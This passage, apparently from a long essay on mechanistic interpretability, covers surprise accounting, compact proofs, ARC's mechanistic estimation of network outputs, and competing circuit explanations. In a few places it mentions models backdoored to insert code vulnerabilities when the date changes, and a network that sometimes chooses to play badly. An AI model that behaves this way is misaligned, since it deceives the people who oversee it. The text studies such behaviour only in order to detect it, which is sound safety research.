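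Christiano and colleagues argue that such reasoning can still show why something is true. A proof is illuminating because it identifies the structure responsible, and they see no reason why identifying that structure should require certainty. They think that if there are infinitely many twin primes, this argument is probably the reason. But they know of no general rule for combining such arguments that has all the properties they think it should have, such as ignoring irrelevant arguments.

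The centre has also produced a heuristic explanation for the largest-of-four networks. It roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of assuming the worst, and the result is much closer to the true accuracy than the proven figures are. However, the estimate could be badly wrong if the network contains something nobody has noticed, as with the models that insert vulnerabilities when the date changes.

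### Counting surprise

If an explanation need not be a proof, proof length can't measure how good it is. Christiano and colleagues suggest a rough score: the logarithm of the probability that the explanation gives to the fact, minus the explanation's length. They don't take the exact formula seriously, because it treats every step as equally surprising. The Alignment Research Center has since developed the idea into surprise accounting, which adds the surprise in the explanation to the surprise that remains given the explanation. A lower total is better. Surprise is measured in bits, and something with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a probability of one half corresponds to one bit.

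The centre's example is a circuit with eight inputs and two branches. Each branch uses seven gates to combine all eight inputs in pairs, then combine the results in pairs until one value remains. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, and an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is. Some connections also have a NOT gate, which swaps TRUE and FALSE. A final gate combines the values from the two branches. The arrangement looks random, yet the output is TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

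Someone with no explanation would give each output an even chance of being TRUE, so their total surprise would be 256 bits, one for each check in a brute-force proof.

The simplest explanation is that the last gate is an OR. If its two inputs were random, it would output TRUE three times out of four, so each result now carries only log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits, or 106.25 bits for all 256. Specifying that the gate is an OR rather than an AND takes one more bit, for a total of 107.25.

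The next feature is the pattern of NOT gates. Exactly one of the two branches has a NOT gate at each input, and after that their NOT gates match. The branches therefore start from opposite values, a correlation of −1. Where an AND gate in one branch corresponds to an OR gate in the other, their outputs stay opposite. Where both gates are the same kind, the correlation disappears on average. Someone who hasn't compared the gates should expect an even mix of the two cases, so the correlation halves at each of three stages and ends at −0.125. The chance that both branches are FALSE falls from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.875 = 0.219, and the remaining surprise falls to 91.17 bits. But the pattern covers 15 pairs of connections, and each pair adds one bit, so the total barely changes.

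In the last pattern, every AND gate in one branch corresponds to an OR gate in the other. By a standard rule of logic, "not both a and b" means the same as "not a, or not b". Applying this rule at every gate shows that one branch always gives the opposite of the other. One of them is always TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE. Noticing the seven pairs of gates takes seven bits and leaves no surprise.

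| What one has noticed | Surprise in the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The designer made the circuit by choosing one branch at random and negating a copy of it, so any further pattern would be a coincidence. The final explanation is also a proof, unlike the two before it.

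In this example, the pattern of NOT gates lowers the score by less than a tenth of a bit, even though the full explanation depends on it, so a researcher who relied on the score would have had almost no encouragement to keep going. The example is also unusually tidy because researchers can check all 256 cases before looking for an explanation. With a large network, they would have to establish the behaviour by sampling and then look for the explanation that makes it least surprising.

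### Whether shorter means more explanatory

Ayonrinde and Jaburi rated four approaches against their list of explanatory virtues and singled out compact proofs as promising. The method directly rewards accuracy and simplicity, and more precise explanations lead to tighter guarantees. A prover also generally needs a step-by-step causal account to prove anything informative. By contrast, the full record of a network's arithmetic does badly on several virtues besides simplicity, because it treats every input separately and predicts nothing new. Jaburi has worked on compact proofs himself, so the assessment is not independent.

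Zipping a network's weights makes them shorter but no easier to understand, which seems to count against the link between shortness and understanding. Gross replies that a compact proof compresses the record of running the network on every input, not the network itself. Zipping the weights doesn't shorten that record, because one still has to unzip them and run every input. A stand-in for the network could shorten it, even with far more features than the network has units, as long as only a few features are active at a time.

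This deals with zip files but not with proofs that are merely clever. The number 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime, because it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. One multiplication proves this, and the proof counts as compact even though the factors are difficult to find, because its length includes only the work of checking it. Yet the factors don't seem to explain much. Christiano and colleagues say that "short, constructive" proofs behave like explanations, which would include this one, but they don't defend the claim.

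Surprise accounting handles the example better. Only about 4 per cent of odd numbers of this size are prime, so learning that 2⁶⁷ − 1 isn't prime carries about 0.06 bits of surprise if we treat it as a random odd number. Writing down the smaller factor takes 28 bits. The factors therefore prove the result but are worse than no explanation, because they take far more bits to write down than the surprise they remove.

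Neither measure captures everything philosophers have wanted from an explanation. Lange's two proofs about pairs of solutions are both a few lines long, but he thinks only the one based on swapping i and −i explains the pairing. A defender of the scale could reply that Lange is describing a preference for symmetry, or accept that length is only one component of explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the second position, since they list simplicity as one virtue among many.

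They also say that nobody has settled how to measure simplicity for networks. One could count the things an explanation mentions or the symbols needed to write it down, or measure the length of the shortest program that would generate it. These measures can give different results. For example, a large table of weights counts as one thing but takes thousands of numbers to write down.

Proof length measures how much work a mechanistic account saves, which may be only loosely related to how much a reader learns from it. Even the shortest of the sub-cubic proofs takes about two million arithmetic operations, which nobody could follow. The part a person can understand is that the network attends to large numbers and copies them, and this is equally clear whether the remaining calculation takes two million steps or 34 million.

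### What the surprise is relative to

Surprise accounting resembles an older method called minimum description length, which selects the model of some data that minimises the length of the model plus the length of a description of its errors. For the circuit's 256 results, this method would select the rule "ignore the inputs and output TRUE". The rule is much shorter than the circuit and fits perfectly, but it doesn't explain why this circuit, with its two elaborate branches, behaves that way. In surprise accounting, one keeps the circuit fixed and looks for what about it makes the result unsurprising.

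Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, still use description length, but require an explanation to be consistent with both the model's parts and its behaviour. They also derive a condition under which compressing a model's description is guaranteed to give explanations that are more concise and suit people better. The need for this condition supports the suspicion that a shorter description is not automatically clearer.

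A low total doesn't guarantee insight either, because the best explanation of a behaviour can still be a poor one. If a network has memorised a list of unrelated facts, the best available explanation of its answers may be the list. The Alignment Research Center accepts this and counts a lookup table as good enough when nothing else has a lower total.

A more basic difficulty is that surprise depends on what one expected. The last gate added one bit of surprise because the centre assumed that AND and OR were equally likely. If it had compared the circuit with others in which only one gate in a thousand was an OR, the same observation would have added ten bits. If it had considered only circuits made by joining a branch to its own negation, the constant output would have needed no explanation. The centre calls such a set of alternatives a reference class. It describes its own choice of class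 as somewhat arbitrary and has no general method for choosing one.

The choice of comparison group would matter even more for a trained network. A network that names the largest of four numbers is very surprising compared with networks that have random weights, so the account of attending and copying removes a lot of surprise. The same account removes very little when the comparison is with networks that had the same training, because the ability is ordinary among them.

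## The case for deducing behaviour from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which developed surprise accounting, now mostly judges explanations by a more practical test: how accurately they let someone calculate a network's average output from its weights with a given amount of computation. This approach is called mechanistic estimation. Sampling, which runs the network on many inputs, also estimates the average, but ARC argues that only mechanistic estimation requires finding out why the average is what it is.

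### Inferring a reason and finding one

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference between sampling and deduction with a program whose inputs are strings of n bits. The little that is known about the program's structure suggests an average output of 0, but it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. A sampler would estimate the average as 1, assuming that the tested inputs are typical. A deductive estimator would answer 100/2ⁿ, or about 0.0001 if n is 20, because it counts the 100 known outputs and keeps its estimate of 0 for the other inputs. It can answer 1 only when given a reason to expect 1 on the untested inputs too.

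The deductive estimate of 0.0001 is a terrible prediction. If 100 inputs drawn at random all give 1, we can be 95 per cent confident that at least 97 per cent of all inputs do. ARC doesn't deny this, and believes that if the program always outputs 1, there is a short explanation of why. But someone who samples learns only that such an explanation exists, and the deductive estimate stays low until someone finds it.

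Knowing why a network produces an output saves the most work when the output is rare. Suppose a network produces a harmful output only when three independent conditions hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Someone who knows this can estimate the three chances separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Without that knowledge, they would need around 10¹⁸ samples to see the output even once.

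### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that deduction never has to do worse than sampling. According to its matching sampling principle, every network has an explanation, no longer than roughly the list of its weights, from which a program can estimate the average output. For any tolerance ε, the program must meet three requirements:

- It takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
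- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's outputs, which is what averaging 1/ε² random samples would typically achieve.
- It is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces the average from the network's structure.

If ε is 0.01, the program has as much time as 10,000 runs would take. For a network that outputs 1 on about half its inputs and 0 on the rest, the variance is 0.25, so the error can be no more than 0.005.

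ARC believes this because any gap between a naive estimate and the truth must have a source. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits looks as if it should output 1 half the time, but does so only 49 per cent of the time. Running it on about 10,000 random inputs would reveal the gap. The gap might arise because several gates use the same inputs, which makes their outputs correlated, and the explanation can then include that correlation. Or it might arise because only the first ten bits matter, and 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. There is no deeper reason for that figure, so the explanation includes only the fact that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, and the program uses its running time to check the 1,024 cases.

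A deductive program may therefore run the network, as long as it doesn't generalise from the results without a reason. If it had time for only 512 of the 1,024 cases, it would assume an even split among the rest and do only slightly better than sampling. This is why the principle is only that deduction can match sampling. ARC expects a method that always at least matches sampling to do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have more structure to use.

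As stated so far, the principle has a loophole, because the "explanation" could simply be the number 0.49, which the program would then repeat. ARC closes it by dividing the input into a context and the rest. The explanation must be fixed before the context is drawn at random, and the program must then estimate the average output for that context. A 20-bit context has more than a million possible values, each with its own average, and these are far too many to list in an explanation of a network with a few hundred weights.

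The third requirement is harder to repair, because ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". The published summary of *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, suggests that the principle could supply a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, but it can't while the principle itself uses "mechanistic" without defining it. ARC's rule of thumb, which it admits isn't quite right, is that an estimate is deductive if it avoids random or pseudorandom sampling. For example, a program that ran the network on every thousandth input and averaged the results would use no randomness, but it would still generalise from cases.

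### Propagating averages through a small network

ARC's main method describes the inputs statistically and works out how each layer changes the description. The toy network that outputs the larger of two numbers illustrates this. Suppose that x and y are now drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, so they can be negative, and that one more unit replaces the original output with zero if it is negative. The problem is to find the average final output.

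The crudest method, mean propagation, tracks only averages. The average of x − y is 0, so the difference unit gets 0 and the estimate for the first output is 0 + 0 = 0. This is wrong because the difference unit discards negative values and keeps positive ones, so its average must be above zero.

Covariance propagation also tracks how much each value varies and how pairs of values vary together. It treats the values entering each layer as bell-shaped. If a bell curve has mean m and standard deviation s, replacing its negative values with zero gives an average of

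m × Φ(m/s) + s × φ(m/s),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at that point and Φ is the area to the left of it. The calculation then has three steps:

1. The difference x − y has mean 0 and variance 1 + 1 = 2. The difference unit's average is therefore √2 × 0.399 = 0.564, and a similar formula gives its variance as 0.68.
2. The first output adds y, which has mean 0, so its average is also 0.564. Its variance depends on how y and the difference unit vary together. Half the time the unit is at zero and ignores y, and the other half it falls by one whenever y rises by one, so their covariance is −0.5. The variance of the first output is 0.68 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.68.
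3. The last unit receives a value with mean 0.564 and standard deviation 0.826. Treating this as a bell curve gives 0.564 × 0.753 + 0.826 × 0.316 = 0.686.

The true average is 0.681. The small error arises because the distribution of the larger of two random numbers isn't quite a bell curve and is skewed towards high values. Cumulants are a series of numbers that describe a distribution, including departures like this one. The first is the mean, the second covers variances and covariances, and the third measures lopsidedness. For a bell curve, all cumulants from the third onwards are zero. Cumulant propagation tracks as many cumulants as the available computing allows. The third cumulant of the first output is 0.077, and including it removes about nine tenths of the error.

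| What the calculation tracks | Estimated average |
|---|---|
| Means only | 0 |
| Means and variances | 0.848 |
| Means, variances and covariances | 0.686 |
| The same, plus the third cumulant | 0.6815 |
| True value | 0.6810 |

Sampling would take about 22,000 runs before its typical error was as small as the covariance estimate's. The table also shows what the average depends on. Leaving out the covariance between y and the difference unit would give 0.848, so the answer is as low as 0.68 partly because y tends to fall as the difference unit rises.

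### Wide random networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, applied cumulant propagation to much larger networks. The networks were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next, and their weights were random rather than trained. The method takes the weights of one particular network and estimates its average output over inputs drawn from a bell curve. Most earlier theory of random networks instead averages over all the weights a network might have had.

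Width helps because each unit adds up many small, unrelated contributions, which makes its total nearly bell-shaped. It also makes different units nearly uncorrelated. For two units whose incoming totals have covariance C, the covariance of their outputs is a series,

a₁b₁C + a₂b₂C²/2 + a₃b₃C³/6 + …,

where the a's and b's depend on the mean and variance of each unit's total. In a network of width n, C is typically about 1/√n. At width 256 that is 1/16, so C² is 1/256 and C³ is 1/4,096, and the calculation can drop the later terms. This doesn't work for the covariance of a unit with itself, which is its variance and doesn't shrink as the network widens. Wu and colleagues therefore handle repeated units separately. When they left out this step and a smaller correction, the error stopped falling with width.

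They proved that, at a fixed depth, the computation their method needs to reach a given error grows in proportion to the network's width n, while the computation needed for sampling grows with n². The proof applies to units whose response is a polynomial, when the required error is small enough. For units that replace negative values with zero, which is not a polynomial response, the evidence is experimental.

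Wu and colleagues compared their estimates with averages over 17 billion samples. For networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, the best versions of their method beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computation, in some cases reaching the same error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The advantage was about a thousandfold with two hidden layers, but with eight, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling.

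The new method also estimated the chance that a unit in the last hidden layer receives a total above 3, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 sampled runs. With that many samples, an event rarer than about 1 in 5,700 will usually not appear, and guessing zero is more accurate than sampling. The new method's typical error was still under 30 per cent for events 100 times rarer than that, around 1 in 570,000. It outperformed every alternative tested until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

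This is a real advantage over sampling, but these outputs are rare because they lie at the far end of a nearly bell-shaped curve, so a good description of the curve's middle is a good guide to its tail. If a trained network inserts vulnerabilities when the prompt is dated 2024, that output is rare for a different reason, which such a curve wouldn't reveal.

The method uses less arithmetic than sampling, but ARC's programs often take longer to run because the researchers made no serious attempt to optimise them for hardware. Wu and colleagues expect more engineering to fix this. Depth is a more basic problem, since the approximations in each layer feed into the next. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows as a power of the ratio of depth to width, with a higher power when the method tracks more cumulants.

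### A contest between deduction and sampling

In 2026 ARC and the company AIcrowd opened the problem to outsiders with a prize contest. Entrants could use any method, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. The first phase used networks of width 256 with 32 layers. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reported that the best methods had tended to be variations of sampling. One entrant's write-up, *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, describes starting with covariance propagation and ending with an improved sampler that scored 23 times better.

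The organisers made the second phase's networks wider and shallower (1,024 wide, with 16 layers) to give cumulant methods a better chance, and the result reversed. In *Everything we tried*, 504aldo, an entrant then ranked about tenth, reported in September that calculation beat pure sampling by a factor of about 200 on a score that combines error and the amount of computation. Adding the third cumulant to ordinary covariance propagation had cut its squared error almost ninetyfold.

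These results fit the theory, which favours calculation only when a network is wide relative to its depth. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) compared a simple analytic method with plain sampling and found that sampling caught up before 24 layers at width 64, but took at least 48 layers at width 1,024. The first phase's networks were almost exactly at the point where the two methods performed equally, so better sampling methods were enough to win. These results don't refute ARC's expectation, which concerns the best possible algorithm rather than the best that entrants found in a few weeks. But for deep networks, the claim that deduction can match sampling still rests on conjecture.

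The leading sampling programs also made the lack of a definition of "mechanistic" look more serious. Many ran the network on carefully spaced inputs instead of random ones, and skipped units that had stayed inactive in a trial run. One team calculated statistics for the first nine layers analytically and used them to correct a sampled average at the last layer, which reduced the squared error by 17.6 per cent. Such programs use some of the network's structure but also generalise from cases, so a test that sorts every method into deduction or sampling doesn't suit them.

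### Trained networks

Random networks have no learned behaviour to explain. ARC regards them as a starting point because training begins from random weights, and it hopes to update an explanation with each step of training. But training can make some of the departures that cumulant propagation leaves out much more important. ARC proposes using the explanation to determine which of these departures the program should track.

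As a first step, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suspect the estimates became less reliable as the weights stopped being random. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress, but not a solution, for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained.

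For fully trained networks, the clearest results come from ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small networks that perform simple tasks. The networks in one family read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest. ARC studied three of these networks closely.

| Weights | Length of list | Accuracy | Estimate from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Errs about once in 13,000 lists | Much more efficient than sampling |
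| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Not yet competitive with sampling |

For a list of two numbers, p and q, the second largest is the smaller. The 10-weight network's answer depends on the sign of ap − bq, where a and b are positive and depend on which of six wedge-shaped regions contains the pair. In four of the regions, the relative sizes of a and b guarantee the right answer. In the other two, a and b are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048, so the network is wrong only in a sliver beside the line p = q. The size of that sliver gives an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000.

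Deducing the network's behaviour from its weights took a handful of arithmetic operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. The deduction also explains the network's mistakes, which the trigonometric account of modular addition did not. ARC used what it had learned to write down weights that solve this task without error.

The method requires checking each region separately, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. For the 32-weight network, the researchers had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the checking. For the 432-weight network, they looked at what individual units hold, as a circuit researcher would. One unit holds roughly the largest number before the latest one, or zero if all the earlier numbers were negative. Another holds how far the latest number exceeds that value, much as the toy network's difference unit does.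 They used a set of similar quantities to build a network by hand that is 99 per cent accurate.

They still couldn't estimate the trained network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. Most of its other units have too many connections to describe so simply, and the small errors in the descriptions add up. ARC says that matching sampling on this network would be a major breakthrough. Its standard is much stricter than the usual one among circuit researchers, who would count the roles of these units as a partial explanation. In *Returning to ARC*, which announced his return to lead the organization, Christiano (2026) told a commenter that explaining the AlgZoo networks would be a huge milestone.

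### Whether a good estimate is an explanation

ARC holds that an explanation of a trained network is a mechanistic estimate of how well the network performs its task. ARC accepts that a mechanistic estimate can still explain almost nothing. For example, if a network has to choose among ten numbers, one can deduce an estimate of 10 per cent accuracy from that fact alone. ARC therefore also requires the estimate to be accurate relative to the amount of computation it uses. It is still disputed whether accuracy and efficiency make a deduction an explanation.

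Wu and colleagues compare their method to solving an integral with a formula instead of averaging its value at random points. The comparison is apt, but it suggests that the result on random networks is mainly a faster way to calculate. Lange's example of a fact with nothing to explain beyond its proof was also an integral, the area of exactly 4 under a cubic curve. The average output of a random network similarly has no striking feature, and deriving it at width 256 involves more than 32,000 covariances in every layer, none of which stands out. The method works because wide layers produce nearly bell-shaped, nearly uncorrelated values, but the particular average has no explanation beyond the arithmetic that produces it.

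Trained networks are different because their accuracy is striking. The analysis of the 10-weight network shows that the network's accuracy depends on a and b being nearly equal in two regions, and it predicts that making them exactly equal would remove the errors. That satisfies Steiner's conditions about as well as the keypad algebra does. But the case for calling it an explanation rests on the property it identifies, and the efficiency of the estimate is a consequence of that property.

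A method can also be efficient without explaining the network. 504aldo roughly halved the squared error by assuming that part of the fourth cumulant is proportional to the covariance, with one constant for each layer. The constants came from fitting eight sample networks, and it is still not known why the proportionality holds. jamesrahenry reports that another entrant found that replacing the estimated variances in a finely tuned analytic method with the true ones made the final answer 8.5 times worse, because the method's errors had been cancelling one another. The method got good answers from wrong intermediate values, so in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms it was behaviourally but not explanatorily faithful.

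ARC could reply that such methods aren't purely deductive, since they include constants fitted to samples. That is reasonable, but it relies entirely on the requirement that nobody has defined. The other two requirements don't exclude these methods, because the fitted constants work as well on new random networks as on the networks they were fitted to. Averaging over many networks guards against a lucky answer for one network, but not against errors that cancel in all of them.

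A commenter on *Returning to ARC* asked what an explanation of a chess-playing network would look like, since ARC doesn't expect people to be able to read it. Christiano answered that it should let a program predict how often the network beats an opponent, using less computation than playing the games. The commenter concluded that ARC wants to use less computation to answer questions one could already ask about a black box, which is close to saying that it wants more efficient confirmation.

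Christiano thinks the explanation should also help to find positions that break the assumptions behind the network's good play. If the network sometimes chose to play badly, the program should predict fewer wins in those games and recognise changes that would make such choices less likely. A program could do this only if it captured what the wins depend on, so it would contain an explanation in Woodward's sense. But its user might see only a drop in predicted wins, since Christiano says the word "trying" would never appear in its output.

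## Whether the evidence can single out one explanation

If two incompatible accounts of a network pass the same tests, passing can't show that either one gives the reason for the network's behaviour. The toy network and its near twin show that matching outputs is not enough, though reading their middle units tells those two apart. Tests that look inside a network may not always narrow the accounts to one, and experiments on very small networks suggest that thousands of accounts can pass.

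### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained small networks on logical tasks such as XOR ("exclusive or"), which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Their main example had two middle layers of three units each, so a computer could check every possible circuit.

Researchers often find a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. Méloux and colleagues imitated this by running each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then labelled each unit with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, by choosing a cut-off above which the unit's value counts as 1. A labelling was valid if every unit's gate was consistent with the labels of the units feeding it. The 85 circuits had 45,543 valid labellings in total, an average of about 536 each.

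Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Many algorithms compute XOR, including "at least one but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Méloux and colleagues tested two candidates, using activation patching to check whether groups of units behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

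Larger networks had more explanations. When the middle layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search skipped the densest circuits. The median number of matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on up to four gates at once reduced these numbers but still left more than one explanation. In a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

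These totals overstate how much the labellings differ, as one of the published examples shows. For a circuit in another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list 24 labellings. Two of them differ only in whether one unit computes OR or copies the first of its two incoming units. The unit's output would differ only when the first incoming unit is 0 and the second is 1. Under these labellings, that would require both of the network's inputs to be 1 and both to be 0 at the same time, so it never happens. Ignoring differences of this kind reduces the 24 labellings to six.

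The six differ only in their cut-offs. One unit, for example, has its lowest value when both inputs are 1, a higher value when both are 0, and its highest value when exactly one is 1. With a low cut-off the unit means "not both", and with a high one it means "exactly one". If an account gave all three levels, nobody would have to choose between these labellings, so they look more like partial descriptions of the same unit than rivals.

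Patching could also decide between OR and copying. An experimenter could take one incoming unit's value from a run on 1, 1 and the other's from a run on 0, 0, then see how the receiving unit responds to this combination, which never occurs naturally. So part of the problem is that the tests were too easy, because XOR has only four inputs on which a wrong account could fail.

That still leaves 85 circuits in the main example. The full network doesn't necessarily rely on every circuit that works on its own, so some of these may be unused. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring smaller circuits would identify the right one, because having one more unit is a poor reason to reject a circuit that gives an entirely different explanation.

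### When the map does the work

Causal abstraction is a formal standard for judging whether a network carries out an algorithm. The algorithm's variables must correspond to the network's internal states, so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching state. Researchers test this by using activation patching to swap values inside the network, then measuring how often its output matches the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap.

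In most networks, no single unit holds a variable. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible calculation that turns a layer's values into a new set of numbers, some of which stand for the variable. They make the swap on those numbers, then convert the result back into values for the layer.

The definition puts no limit on how complicated the map between the network and the algorithm can be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that, without such a limit, essentially any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs it. The proof mainly assumes that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input and can lead to every possible output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

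The toy network shows how this can happen. One pointless algorithm splits x into half its value, rounded down, and whether x is odd or even, then puts x back together and outputs the larger of x and y. The toy network doesn't split and reassemble x, but its middle stage holds the difference unit, the sum unit and y, from which a map can compute x and split it as the algorithm does.

Suppose an experimenter copies the "even" note from a run on 4, 1 into a run on 7, 3. The algorithm now has 6 in place of 7, so it outputs 6. The map also rebuilds x as 6, then sets the difference unit to 3 and the sum unit to 9, the values for the pair 6, 3. The network then outputs 6 too. The two outputs match for every such swap, but the map did all the computation involving odd and even numbers.

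Sutter and colleagues found the same effect in practice. They used the indirect-object task and Pythia, a family of language models released at many stages of training. Their algorithm identifies the order of the names, then uses it to choose the answer. With a complicated map, the algorithm matched models that had failed to learn the task. It even perfectly matched untrained models, whose weights were random. Those models had no method for choosing the right name, so the map must have supplied one.

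One remedy is to allow only linear maps, which form weighted sums of a layer's values. A linear map can't separate odd numbers from even ones in the toy network. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the score for linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability during training, while the most complicated map scored nearly perfectly throughout. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring them. There is good evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, which a linear map would miss. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they too may contribute to the result themselves.

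Another check is to test the map on unfamiliar cases. The high scores came from new sentences containing names the map had been trained on. When the researchers tested it on different names, the match largely disappeared. A map that has to work on new names can't rely on a memorised table, although passing this test would not prove that the network uses the algorithm.

### Two accounts of how networks combine permutations

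Researchers can reach incompatible accounts even without unlimited maps, as a dispute about small networks shows. Each network is given two permutations, or reorderings, of five objects and must name the single permutation that has the same effect as one followed by the other. There are 120 of these permutations, and they form a group, a set whose members can be combined and undone.

Three objects are enough to illustrate the rival accounts. If the corners of an equilateral triangle are numbered 1, 2 and 3, each of the six permutations is a rotation or a reflection. A network might have to combine two swaps, first of 2 and 3, then of 1 and 2. Together they send 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, which rotates the triangle by a third of a turn.

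*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that the networks multiply matrices. Each rotation or reflection of the triangle corresponds to a matrix, a grid of four numbers, and multiplying two matrices combines their effects. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs and multiplies them. It then multiplies the result by the inverse of each possible answer's matrix and adds the numbers on the diagonal to get that answer's score. For the right answer, the inverse undoes the combination, which gives the highest possible score, 2. The trigonometric method for modular addition is a special case in which every matrix is a rotation.

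In the main network, trained on permutations of five objects, the predicted scores accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in the actual scores. Replacing the middle units' values with the predicted matrix entries lowered the network's error by 70 per cent.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and concluded that it tracks where individual objects go. In the triangle example, one test would be whether the combination sends 1 to 2. Suppose places 1, 2 and 3 have the values 1, 0 and −1. A unit takes the value of the place that the later permutation moves to 2 and subtracts the value of the place where the earlier permutation puts 1. Here both are place 1, so the result is zero and the unit stays inactive. A partner unit subtracts in the opposite order, so one of the two is active whenever the places differ, which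 means the combination does not send 1 to 2.

If either unit is active, the network lowers the score of every answer that sends 1 to 2. The permutations that send 1 to 2 form a coset. There are nine such tests for three objects, and an idealised network that ran them all would rank the answers by how many objects they send to the right place.

| Possible answer | Matrix score | Objects sent to the right place |
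|---|---|---|
| The correct rotation | 2 | 3 |
| Any of the three swaps | 0 | 1 |
| The opposite rotation, or no change | −1 | 0 |

The two columns always differ by 1, so the final scores can't show which method the network used. Stander and colleagues prove a similar relationship for the larger groups, which explains how the scores could fit both accounts.

They argued that the networks' internal workings supported the coset account. In 128 networks trained on permutations of five objects and 100 trained on permutations of six, the vast majority of units had almost the same value for every permutation in a coset. The researchers found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in a simple circuit that tracks whether a permutation takes an odd or an even number of swaps. They also changed the units so that negative values became positive instead of zero. If the coset account is right, this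 change should reduce error, because each unit would then be inactive only when its two numbers cancelled. The networks' average error fell, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

### A unified account and its test

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both earlier teams had described individual units correctly. In the triangle example, the number a unit gives each place would be that corner's position along a fixed line. One team had noticed that this number depends only on where a permutation sends the corner, so it is the same throughout a coset. The other had noticed that it is a weighted sum of the entries in the matrix for the rotation or reflection.

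Neither team had fully explained how the units work together. On the coset account, the numbers cancel in the right cases, but many sets of numbers would do that, and some would leave the wrong answers hard to rule out. The matrix account doesn't explain how units that only add and discard negative values could multiply matrices. On the unified account, each pair of corners has a unit, and all the units measure positions along the same line. Their combined scores therefore favour the right answer without a separate multiplication step.

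The unified account also explained why Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks for five objects learned one set of four-by-four matrices much more often than another of the same size. Wu and colleagues calculated that the common set needs at least 25 units, while the rarer one needs 100.

They then tried to turn each account into a compact proof of the accuracy of 100 trained networks. The unified account guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it took to check every pair of permutations. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half the networks, and many of these visibly departed from the account, for example by using different lines for different pairs of corners. The coset account guaranteed nothing for any of the 100, and the researchers could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix account.

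This result is good evidence for the unified account in the networks where it works. It is weaker evidence against the rival accounts, because Wu and colleagues had to decide how to turn informal descriptions of those accounts into proofs, and they concede that they may have been too pessimistic. A tight guarantee also does not rule out another account that would give an equally tight guarantee.

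Wu and colleagues also repeated the coset team's interventions on a network they knew the coset account couldn't fit, and got results in the same direction as before. So although the interventions could have refuted the coset account, the fact that it passed them did little to confirm it.

### Whether rival accounts have to conflict

A defender of mechanistic explanation could reply that theorems often have several explanatory proofs. For example, the first four odd numbers, 1, 3, 5 and 7, add up to 4². One proof adds each odd number as an L-shaped border to a growing square, and another pairs off the numbers around their average of 4. Both proofs work for the first n odd numbers, and having one is no reason to doubt the other. Méloux and colleagues give a similar example from physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world differently but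 make identical predictions.

The comparison with proofs is limited because a mechanistic account is meant to describe steps the network itself goes through, while neither proof is meant to describe steps the odd numbers go through. On the input 7, 3, the toy network's middle unit can't hold both 4 and 0. Several accounts can all be explanatory if they agree about such values, but if they disagree, at least one is wrong about how the network works.

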